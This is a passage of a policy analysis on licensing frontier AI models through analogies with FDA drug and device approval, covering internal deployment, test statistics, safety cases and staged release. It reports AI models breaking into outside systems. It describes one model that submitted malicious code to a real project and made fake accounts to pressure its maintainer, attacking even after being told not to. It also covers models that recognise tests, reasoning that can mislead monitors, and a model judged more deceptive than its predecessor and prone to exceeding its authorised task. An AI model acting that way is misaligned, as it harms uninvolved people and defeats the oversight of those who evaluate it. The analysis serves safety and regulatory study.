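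The definition also affects what a regulator can learn after approval. Because all copies of a hip implant are alike, the FDA can combine the experience of thousands of patients who have it. If 50 companies run altered versions of an AI model and five report serious incidents, the regulator has to find out whether the fault is in the alterations or in the original model, in which case all 50 versions may have it.

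Carpenter suggests developing standard tests for a set of known models and adapting them for new variants. An order based on capability could do this by treating an altered version as new only if a short set of tests showed a dangerous gain. That would remove most harmless alterations from the queue, though somebody would still have to run the tests.

It makes sense to hold the developer responsible for what the model can do, and the company that builds a product on it responsible for how it is used. Carpenter and Ezell warn that companies deploying a model often lack the expertise and inside information to test it as thoroughly as its developer could. The FDA has suggested a voluntary file through which developers could supply such information for medical products. A developer's licence could make this disclosure compulsory for every kind of product.

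### Harm to people who never chose the product

When the FDA weighs a device's benefits against its risks, both usually fall on the same patient. DermaSensor might lead to an unnecessary referral for a patient, but it might also find that patient's melanoma. By contrast, the victims of a cyberattack have usually gained nothing from the AI model that helped the attacker.

Hugging Face, for instance, had no part in the OpenAI test in which models broke into its systems. Rep. Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the serious risks of AI, and all of these can hurt people who have never used a model.

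Consent and commercial pressure therefore offer less protection than they do in medicine. Patients can refuse an implant, but a hospital has no say in whether it is attacked. A developer may lose customers if its product harms them, but outsiders who are harmed have no purchases to withdraw. Legislators could instead make the developer pay for that harm. The draft SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, as Hashim and colleagues report. That description fits the Hugging Face break-in well, but it fits less well when a criminal deliberately uses a model and the model does what the criminal wants.

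Other regulators already deal with harm to third parties. Aircraft can crash onto people on the ground, and the live virus in the oral polio vaccine can spread from a vaccinated child to other people and, in rare cases, paralyse them. Vaccines were also among the first medicines that the US government controlled before sale. Carpenter and Ezell note that a 1902 law gave vaccines something like an approval requirement, about three decades before other drugs had one.

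A licensing law could include a fixed limit on risk, like aviation's limit on catastrophic failures. The regulator would weigh benefits against risks for a model's users and separately limit the risk to everyone else. The FRONTIER Act combines the two assessments in a single comparison.

A ceiling works only if someone can estimate the risk, and Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet assign reliable probabilities to the worst harms from AI. They also describe the risk as "highly diffusive and contagious". A faulty hip harms the patients who receive it, while a fault in a model can spread to every product built on it, and a stolen copy can cause harm far from the company that trained the model. The comparison with vaccines is weaker here because infectious disease specialists know many of the warning signs to look for.

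Carpenter and Ezell conclude that common international rules matter much more for AI than for medical products. An unapproved device sold abroad mainly endangers patients there, but an unapproved model can attack computers in any country. Developers might also move to the countries with the weakest rules.

There is some evidence against a regulatory race to the bottom. European countries once regulated medicines less strictly than the United States but later moved towards the American approach, and many observers now consider Europe the stricter of the two. Large training runs are also hard to hide from the companies that supply the computers, at least while dangerous models need so much computing power.

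### Models at work before release

Frontier developers, unlike the maker of IDx-DR, use their strongest models before selling them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the unreleased models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests.

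The sources are anonymous, but public events support part of the account. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven for more than 150 years. Unreleased models also carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

According to Mills, people in both companies have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did so, a licence required only for release, like the MONITOR Act's, would never apply to the most capable models. Refusing a licence would keep a model from customers, but its developer could still use it, perhaps to help build the next one. Such a law could even encourage companies to keep their best models internal. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

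A rejected model also remains worth stealing. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug usually sits on a shelf, with little risk that anyone will steal it for another use. But a model rejected for being too good at hacking would attract thieves because of that ability. A refusal should therefore come with duties to secure the weights, limit who may use them or, in extreme cases, delete them.

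Drug law offers a good reply to the objection that licensing comes too late. In the United States, a company must obtain investigational status from the FDA before it gives an experimental drug to people in a trial. Regulation therefore begins when people are first exposed to the drug, which happens before it is sold. Trials then proceed in phases, from basic toxicity tests in healthy volunteers to tests in patients. A developer could likewise run a new model in isolation, then give it a few tools, and allow wide use by staff only after regulators had seen the results.

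Proposals differ on which activities should require approval. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring it for large training runs, some later modifications or running a large data centre. Mark and Scher concentrate on training, publishing a model's weights and offering access through an API, which lets outside customers use a model on the developer's computers. Internal use falls between training and customer access, so a law that covers only those three activities could miss it. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft SAFE AI Act would cover internal use by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment.

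The table sets out what a regulator could learn at four possible points of approval.

| Point of approval | What the regulator could check | What it would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Security, isolation and the plan for testing | What the finished model will be able to do |
| Before internal use | Results from the finished model in isolation | How the model will act with real tools on long tasks |
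| Before release to customers | Records of internal use and attempts to defeat the safeguards | What a much larger group of users will try |
| Before publication of the weights | Attempts to remove the safeguards by retraining | What other people will later add to the model |

Approval before training would rest mostly on forecasts, since there would be no model to test. However, a regulator could prevent a dangerous model from being created only at this stage. Nuclear regulators face a similar choice and normally require two permissions, one to build a reactor and one to operate it. For AI, the strongest case is for approval before internal use, because the regulator could examine a finished model before outsiders were exposed to it.

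Enforcement would be harder than in medicine. Hospitals, research funders and outside statisticians take part in drug trials, so a company would struggle to conceal one. An AI developer can use a new model in its own research without outsiders knowing. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but officials get only the company's own account. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

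On-site inspectors would see more. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and the White House has advocated similar steps across the industry. Anthropic did this voluntarily, but governments can make such supervision compulsory and pay for it on a large scale, as they do in banking. Carpenter and Ezell report that US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners as of May 2022. There are far fewer frontier AI companies to inspect, though inspectors would need scarcer skills.

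Requiring a licence for internal use would have drawbacks, because developers have to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous and may want to use it to repair security flaws before attackers find them. The law could exempt isolated tests and require approval when staff connect the model to real systems or use it to develop its successor. The delay for approval need not be long. Amodei announced that Anthropic would voluntarily wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. The company has also voluntarily postponed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

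The draft SAFE AI Act goes further than drug or device law. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. The FDA can reject a new device, but it does not control how quickly a company invents the next one. Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months, and developers could train several new models in that time.

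### Withdrawing a model

A developer can switch off a hosted model far faster than surgeons can remove an implant, but a shutdown does not erase malicious code the model has already written or instructions it has given. A sudden shutdown can also harm customers who depend on the model, and would be dangerous if a hospital used it to schedule operations. A licence should therefore require the developer to keep an older, approved model ready as a replacement.

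Model weights are hard to recall once they are published. If 10,000 people download a model and 99% of them delete it when a regulator asks, 100 people still have working copies, which they can duplicate or retrain to remove the safeguards. The developer may not know who these people are and cannot force them to install a safer version.

Carpenter's draft identifies another gap in laws that apply only to sales. Drug companies earn money from each unit, so they normally start selling a product once it is approved, but AI developers often share a model widely before they charge for it. A licence would therefore have to apply when a developer makes the weights available, whether or not anyone pays.

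Downloadable models need stronger proof, so a regulator could require the developer to offer a model only as a hosted service for several months before publishing its weights. During that time, an outside team could try to remove the safeguards by retraining the model, and the regulator could assume, when deciding, that other people would succeed in removing them. Carpenter and Ezell mention research into models that resist harmful retraining, but in 2024 they considered it an open question how much this would help.

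Such a rule would not affect most open-weight models if they fell below the level of ability that triggers a full review. It would restrict the most capable ones, a real loss for researchers and smaller companies that want to study or adapt them. Even a long hosted period could not show how people would use the weights in private.

### Requirements that may need secrecy

The next company can read a published De Novo order to see what it has to prove. Publishing some AI requirements could also help attackers. A full list of the questions a biological filter must block would reveal what officials fear and, by omission, what they have overlooked. If test questions were published, a developer could train its model to do well on them without making it safer. The threshold in the White House's June 2026 order is classified.

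Mark and Scher describe a case from nuclear physics in which secrecy had a large effect. In 1940 scientists in the United States stopped publishing some of their papers. One of the withheld papers showed that graphite would work well as a moderator, the material that helps sustain the reaction in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Their programme might have changed if the American result had been published.

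Publishing a safety threshold could give attackers useful information. If a regulator announced that a model becomes dangerous once it can help with a particular laboratory step, would-be attackers would learn which step is hardest. Mark and Scher see the Atomic Energy Act, under which the US government classifies sensitive nuclear research, as a precedent for classifying some AI research.

But secrecy removes much of what makes De Novo valuable. A later applicant cannot prepare for a test it has never seen, or tell whether officials treated a rival more generously. A foreign developer whose staff cannot obtain US security clearance would be especially disadvantaged. Mistakes may also last longer, since outside experts cannot point them out.

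Regulators can keep part of a requirement secret and publish the rest, much as schools publish a syllabus but not the exam questions. The NRC's public rules describe in general terms the attackers that a nuclear plant must resist, and the agency gives operators more detail in confidence. An AI regulator could publish the type of ability it tests, the number of attempts allowed, the pass mark and the reasons for each decision. It could show the tasks only to cleared staff at the companies and to independent reviewers, who would check that the regulator applied the same standard to everyone.

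Some information would also need to stay secret only temporarily. Once software companies have fixed a security flaw and customers have installed the fix, the regulator could publish the test that relied on the flaw. Some biological knowledge can remain dangerous for decades, so the public would have to rely more on the independent reviewers for decisions that involve it.

### What approval could still do

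Carpenter and Ezell think that approval regulation has advantages over testing rules alone. A regulator usually wants more evidence than a company would demand of itself, so the prospect of a refusal leads the company to run more tests. That prospect also gives the regulator power over how the company runs them. A company that expects to seek approval for many future products has a reason to earn the regulator's trust now. This incentive could be strong for frontier developers, which release new models often, but only if they cannot avoid review by keeping those models internal.

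They also point out that the FDA gained its present powers gradually. The 1906 drug law let the federal government inspect medicines and remove them from the market, but not block them beforehand. Review before sale was added in the 1930s, and a requirement to prove effectiveness followed in 1962, after crises and advances in the science of testing. AI regulators could learn in a similar way from registration and incident reports. Carpenter's draft gives the example of a registration rule under which officials sometimes discover unregistered models. Those discoveries would give them a minimum figure for how many unregistered models exist.

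This gradual approach has a weakness, because a severe enough disaster might leave no good opportunity to apply the lesson. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge this and say the most catastrophic risks may call for stricter rules from the start. A legislature could combine the approaches by requiring the few companies with the most capable models to get approval and the rest only to register.

They consider the greatest obstacles to approval to be the difficulty of enforcing the rules and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Enforcement looks more practical than it did in 2024, now that one leading developer has given outside evaluators access and members of Congress have drafted a bill to require it. Better access will help less if evaluators do not know which test results indicate catastrophic risk.

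## Whether tests before release can give reasonable assurance

A regulator could require reasonable assurance for a frontier model, as the FDA does for medical devices, but only if test results predict well what the model will do after release.

### Patients and attackers

A clinical trial works because the people in it resemble the people who will later use the product. IDx tested its software at ordinary clinics, so the share of cases it missed there is a fair estimate of the share it will miss at similar clinics. The software does the same job for every patient, and no patient tries to fool it.

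Medical researchers also have a good idea of what to look for. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage, which is a familiar danger because many drugs place heavy demands on the liver. Doctors have established ways to measure the damage and know what it can lead to. Such harms are more likely to occur often enough in trials for ordinary statistical methods to work.

Users give frontier models tasks that no tester thought of, and some users try to make the models do harm. The worst harms should be too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size.

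### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of causing serious harm each time someone uses it, independently of other uses. The chance of *n* uses without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a tester sees no harm in *n* uses, the highest value of *p* consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%. For large *n*, it is about 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

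After 300 tests with no failures, a tester can say only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests with no failures, or about 474,000 with one. At that rate, a model used 10 million times a day could still have 100 serious failures a day.

Drug trials have the same limitation. A trial of 3,000 patients with no deaths cannot rule out a reaction that kills one patient in 2,000, which is one reason regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval. AI developers have an advantage because a computer can run 300,000 tests far more cheaply than a hospital can recruit 300,000 patients. The greater difficulty is that the calculation assumes the tests are independent and resemble real use.

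The second assumption fails when attackers search for failures. If one prompt in 100,000 gets past a model's safeguards, an attacker who automatically tries 300,000 different prompts has a 95% chance of finding one that works. The attacker can then reuse or share it. For deliberate misuse, a regulator would learn more from how long a skilled team needs to defeat the safeguards than from the failure rate on randomly chosen prompts.

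Tests may also fail together. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 scenarios 300 times each, for a total of 300,000 tests. If the result depends entirely on the scenario, the developer has only 1,000 independent tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3% instead of 0.001%. Even if the correlation between runs of the same scenario is only 0.1, a standard approximation gives the equivalent of about 9,700 independent tests. The limit is then about 0.03%.

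The incident rate found in testing depends heavily on the choice of tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases, found by searching the company's own records, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same partner, which had told the models they had no internet access, although a configuration mistake had connected them. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases, or one in 47,000. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found the same three and one more, or one in 120 million. The lower rate is not good evidence that the models are safer, because most of the added transcripts probably gave them no opportunity to attack anyone.

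### What the UK investigation found

A more serious case occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI had asked several models to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards against cyber misuse that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). The test is therefore better evidence of the model's own tendencies than of what an ordinary customer would see.

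In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's attempt to find out why Mythos 5 carried out an attack during a test. AISI restarted the task in a simulation from just before the attack, using a summary of the model's earlier work, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

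When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, it often said that the attack would harm a real person. Five of the other six models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm. A regulator that tested models mainly by questioning them could therefore pass a model that answers correctly but acts differently during a long task.

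Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each challenge began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, which gave the model a reason to try something new. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not go through with an attack, the main reason it gave in its written reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
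|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but their scores do not mean the same thing. GPT-5.5 sometimes developed an attack and mostly gave up because of practical obstacles, so it might have gone further in an easier setting or with greater ability. Opus 5.5 never developed one. Even so, if each of the 100 scenarios counts once, the rule of three allows a true rate of up to about 3% for Opus 5.5, and that limit applies only to challenges like these.

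The reasons in the table come from the models' written reasoning, which may not show what caused their behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge this, but say they could not have understood the incident at all without the written reasoning.

### Models that recognise tests

The newer Anthropic models in the study attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the challenge was a test of their conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the models had become safer or better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra usually concluded that its surroundings were artificial, so it might behave better or worse if it believed that real people were involved.

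Making a test safer can also make it easier for a model to recognise. AISI's original challenge, with real internet access, was realistic but exposed outsiders to an attack. The later simulations could not hurt anyone, but models could recognise them more easily. A regulator could reduce the problem by replaying real work from inside the company and measuring how often a model identifies a task as a possible test. The regulator should give good behaviour less weight if the model often did so.

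Bad behaviour in a simulation is still informative, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat it as important evidence even when the model has said that its targets are not real. In July, Mythos 5 said this about a real person, and some models have said in ordinary use that they are in a simulation.

### Tests that miss what a model can do

Tests of ability are weak in a different way, because a low score may reflect a lack of effort by the testers. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a blog summary of an AISI test, reports that the model did better as it used more computing power. AISI tested it with up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and it was still improving at that limit. A company that stopped at 10 million tokens could honestly have reported a lower score, while a well-funded attacker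 could pay for more.

The practice networks in that test had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not show that the model could break into a well-protected bank. AISI also expects tests on undefended networks to stop distinguishing between the most capable models. Once several models solve every task, a regulator can no longer use the test to tell whether a new model is slightly or vastly more dangerous.

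Refusals also make it harder to interpret a test that finds no sabotage. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reported no confirmed sabotage by four models, but frequent refusals. When a model refuses a task, the tester can't tell whether it would have sabotaged the work. Suppose a model refuses 400 of 1,000 tasks and completes the other 600 honestly. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 0.5% on the sabotage rate for tasks the model accepts, instead of the 0.3% it would give for 1,000 honest completions. It gives no limit for the tasks the model refused.

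Outside evaluators often have too little time and access to resolve such doubts. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, evaluators may be unable to design a test for the particular model or repeat one that has gone wrong, so they can miss a danger or overestimate it.

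Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access for evaluators. At the lowest, evaluators send the model requests, read its answers and receive little information about it. At the middle level, they can also see some of its internal workings. At the highest, they can examine all of its internal workings, retrain it and see comprehensive information about how the company built and tested it. Charnock and colleagues think the lowest level might suit minor updates, and the highest might suit deployment decisions that depend on the results. A licensing decision would always depend on the results, so by this reasoning evaluators should normally have the highest level.

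Developers have some reason to resist giving access to evaluators, who could leak trade secrets or details that would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think companies could control this risk with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot in which four outside organisations, including Apollo and METR, work in a secure environment on its premises (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The pilot's rules cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

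### The model that OpenAI did not release

Despite their weaknesses, tests before release have already stopped the release of a frontier model. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

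Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that an OpenAI model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. In separate evaluations, the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised task and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Jain also described high levels of deception and a failure to check back for further directions.

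OpenAI gave up a major product launch by making this decision, which is good evidence that a company can take its own tests seriously. The decision also shows that a test can be useful without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. A single clear failure can justify holding a model back, so a regulator could already use such evidence to refuse approval. An approval would be much harder to defend, because even many clean results may not justify a release.

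The two reported results compared a model with an earlier one, so they share the weakness of clearance by comparison, which is that the earlier model may itself be unsafe. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the series, attempted to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's simulated runs. That figure is hard to interpret because the model identified the setting as artificial, but it would be a poor standard for the next model to beat.

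*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but argues that a private company should not make that decision. OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions. A company with weaker finances or less concern about public opinion might have released a model with the same scores. Under a licensing law, the regulator would see the results and apply the same standard to both companies.

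### When nobody can assign a probability

Carpenter and Ezell raise an objection that better access alone would not answer. Medical regulators usually know which harms to look for and have mathematical models of how often they occur, but regulators may lack both for the worst harms from AI. Carpenter and Ezell draw on the economist Frank Knight, who described uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. They also discuss "radical uncertainty", in which people cannot even list the events.

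This matters for any law that weighs benefits against catastrophic risk, as the FRONTIER Act would. Suppose again that a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits and could cause $500 billion in damage. If one expert puts the chance of that damage at 0.1% and another puts it at 10%, the expected loss is $0.5 billion by the first estimate and $50 billion by the second. Whether the model passes depends on which expert the regulator believes, and there may be no feasible test that would show which one is right.

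Testers also cannot search for dangers they have not imagined. Banks and their regulators used stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but Carpenter and Ezell note that these tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, has the same limitation.

A regulator assessing a possible terrible outcome would have to consider how people would respond to the danger, as well as the danger itself. Otherwise it could block any model because of a sufficiently frightening story, however weak the evidence for that story. Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that regulators should ban anything for which someone can imagine such an outcome.

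There is also a good reply to their objection, and much of it comes from their own account of drug law. The need for approval gave drug companies a reason to test more, and review standards developed together with pharmacology and experimental methods. An AI licence could create a similar demand for better tests, since a developer that found a more convincing test could get its model to market sooner.

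The history only partly supports this reply. Some of the most important advances came from outside the approval process, such as cancer drug research at the National Cancer Institute that shaped the system of phased trials. So governments would need to fund independent research on AI testing as well as require tests. Companies also have an incentive to favour tests that their models will pass. A regulator could counter this by planting known flaws in a model and checking whether a proposed test detects them.

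AI regulators will also have to learn mostly from smaller incidents and near misses. The FDA often approves drugs on the basis of a substitute measure, such as whether a tumour shrinks, because waiting to see who lives longer would take years. A test in which a model attacks a simulated person is also a substitute measure, but researchers do not yet know how closely its results track real harm. They can use each well-documented incident to check.

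### Safety cases

One alternative to a single pass mark is a safety case, in which the developer claims that a system is safe enough for a particular use, divides that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. In the simplest kind, the developer argues that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm, even with its safeguards off and experts trying to get its best performance. This avoids the problem of rare failures, because a model that cannot design a weapon will not do so even once in 100,000 attempts. But developers can no longer use this argument once a model gains the ability.

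After that, the case has to rest on the model's conduct and on safeguards. Suppose a developer claims that a model attempts serious harm in at most one task in 1,000, and that a monitoring program misses at most 1% of those attempts. Together, the claims imply that an attempt gets past the monitor in at most one task in 100,000. About 3,000 tasks with no attempts would support the first claim, and 300 attempts, all detected, would support the second. The developer therefore needs roughly 3,300 tests instead of the 300,000 needed to test the combined rate directly.

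The saving depends on the monitor catching the model's real attempts as reliably as it catches the ones used to test it. Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of "motivated reasoning" in Mythos 5, which often gave invalid reasons for believing its target was simulated. They cite Anthropic's analysis of an earlier incident, which concluded that the company's monitor would probably have missed the model's behaviour because the model's reasoning made the attack look acceptable. If such reasoning led the monitor to miss half the attempts, the failure rate would be one in 2,000, fifty times what the developer claimed.

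Boeing's estimate for the 787 battery went wrong in a similar way, because it depended on an assumption that nobody had tested properly. The regulator should therefore pay an independent team to look for flaws in each safety case, with enough time to run its own experiments. The regulator would also need the power to reject a case because one step is weak, even if every test has a good score.

OpenAI published initial guidelines for safety cases in September 2026. They cover technical safeguards, the company's working practices and investigations of incidents. Including investigations is useful because a real incident can disprove a claim that held in thousands of tests.

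Safety cases have drawbacks for a licensing regime. They may be long, different from one another and hard to compare, whereas a pass mark is easy to check and applies equally to all companies. A developer can also write a persuasive safety case for a weak system. A regulator could limit these problems by setting pass marks for what it can measure, such as the share of attacks a monitor catches, and requiring an argument for the rest.

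### Staged release

A developer can also release a model in stages and collect evidence at each one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes three stages for the company's models: research in an isolated environment, use by staff under close monitoring, and public release with protection against misuse. Early results can lead a company to act before a model is finished. In August 2026, OpenAI cited preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the company's highest level of cyber risk as one reason for slowing development and strengthening safeguards (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*).

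A regulator could use the rule of three to decide how quickly to expand a release. If a model has completed 3,000 tasks without serious harm, its failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. Allowing 30,000 more tasks could therefore lead to about 30 failures, and allowing 6,000 could lead to about six. If each stage is *k* times as large as all the earlier use without serious harm, the regulator has to accept the possibility of about 3*k* failures. It could choose *k* according to how serious and reversible the failures would be.

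This calculation again assumes that use stays similar. Company staff and selected partners are less likely than the general public to attack a model's safeguards, so a clean record with them is weak evidence about misuse. An outside team would have to try to defeat the safeguards before the public stage. Somebody must also notice the failures, and Anthropic's first search of its own transcripts missed an incident from months earlier.

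When regulators leave evidence until after approval, companies may be slow to produce it. For drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies after five years, according to research cited by Carpenter and Ezell. A staged licence gives developers a stronger reason to produce this evidence, because they cannot offer the model to more customers until the regulator has seen it.

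Staged release works best for failures that are individually tolerable, such as an agent deleting a customer's files when a backup exists. It is a poor way to learn about a harm that should never happen. At the 95% limit, each new stage would have to be less than a third as large as all previous use to keep the expected number of failures below one, and the regulator would still be accepting a real chance of catastrophe. Before anyone outside the company used the model, the developer would need strong evidence either that the model could not cause such a harm or that several independent safeguards would stop it.
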